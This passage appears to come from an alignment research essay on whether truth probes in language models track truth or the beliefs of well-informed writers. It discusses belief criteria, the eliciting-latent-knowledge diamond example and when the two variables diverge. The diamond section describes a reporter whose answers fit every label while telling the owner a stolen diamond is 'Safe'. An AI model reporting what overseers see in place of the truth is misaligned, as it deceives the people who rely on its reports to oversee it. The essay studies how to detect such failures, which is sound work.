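| Accuracy | The beliefs are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | Yes, because experts answer these correctly |
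| Coherence | The beliefs roughly follow logic and probability, survive rewording and extend to combined sentences | Yes, except where experts are silent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the beliefs works for every subject | Possibly |
| Use | The model relies on the beliefs to decide what to write | Yes, if expert opinion helps it answer |

To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was relying on that representation. But the model would make the same recommendation if the representation tracked what a sensible writer would say about umbrellas, rather than the truth.

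They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test in a model trained on most of the internet. They acknowledge that reasonableness may be a better standard for models trained on specially selected text. For example, if a model is trained on historical texts, even a perfect Truth variable would fail a test of accuracy wherever those texts were misleading.

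The condition most likely to separate T from S is how beliefs should change when new evidence arrives, which is left for later work. The proposed experiment with cell counts in Talkie's prompt would test this.

### A dictionary that fits the labels

Correct answers may also not reveal what a variable represents because it is easy to make sentences true if one can choose freely what their words mean. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word of a language. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation.

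The reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined needs a dictionary that links English words to the predictor's internal variables. Even if developers could guarantee that the reporter always answers honestly according to its dictionary, training on people's labels would still determine which dictionary it uses.

| Scene | Diamond in the room | Owner sees a diamond | Owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|
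| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes | "Safe" |
| Theft in plain view | No | No | "Gone" |
| Theft behind a fake screen | No | Yes | "Safe" |

A dictionary that links "the diamond is safe" to the middle column is consistent with every label. All of the reporter's answers are true by that dictionary, even though the owner has lost the diamond.

A preference for simplicity, together with more training scenes, would rule out contorted dictionaries, such as one in which "diamond" means a diamond on weekdays and an egg on Sundays. But it may not rule out a dictionary that reports what the owner sees or what experts believe, because those are also simple quantities. A truth probe is a small dictionary of the same kind, so labels that repeat experts' mistakes can favour a probe that reads expert opinion.

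Better labels only partly solve the problem, because if the predictor is wrong about the diamond, a reporter that translates it faithfully will give a false answer. It may help to study how the predictor uses each variable and when each one first appears during training, since neither depends on labels.

### Whether the remaining difference matters

If a variable has the same value as T for every statement a model will ever process, a developer can use it to detect the model's lies equally well whether it represents truth or the best-informed writer's belief. Some philosophers are content to leave undecided what the frog's signal represents. Daniel Dennett thought the indeterminacy did no harm, and Bergman (2021), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, compares it to vagueness. People use the word "bald" successfully even though there may be no fact about exactly when a man becomes bald.

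*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues against this tolerance. Scientists disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect or a black dot, but they are reluctant to conclude that there is no answer. If there is none, many unconscious states in humans may have no definite content either, which would conflict with the best theories in cognitive science. This objection is serious for a theory of the mind, but it doesn't affect when the alarm goes off.

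The greater danger is that truth and the best-informed belief may not continue to agree. A frog that has met only flies will still snap at a pellet, and ocean bacteria that steer by the Earth's magnetic field were safe until someone brought a magnet. Truth and the best-informed belief agreed about the Exponential Time Hypothesis only until an AI system completed a proof that no specialist had seen.

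How much to worry depends on why truth and the best-informed belief agree. No discovery could make an all-knowing writer wrong or show that Conan Doyle got Holmes's address wrong when he invented it, so those cases are no concern. Agreement that depends on shared evidence ends when the model learns something the writer doesn't know, and a fact with no known trace can become checkable when somebody finds new evidence. Until then, a variable that represents the truth and one that represents a well-informed person's belief might match perfectly, but afterwards they might give opposite answers. Developers who trust a probe because their model knows only what specialists know should test the probe again once the model can run its own experiments or search for its own proofs.
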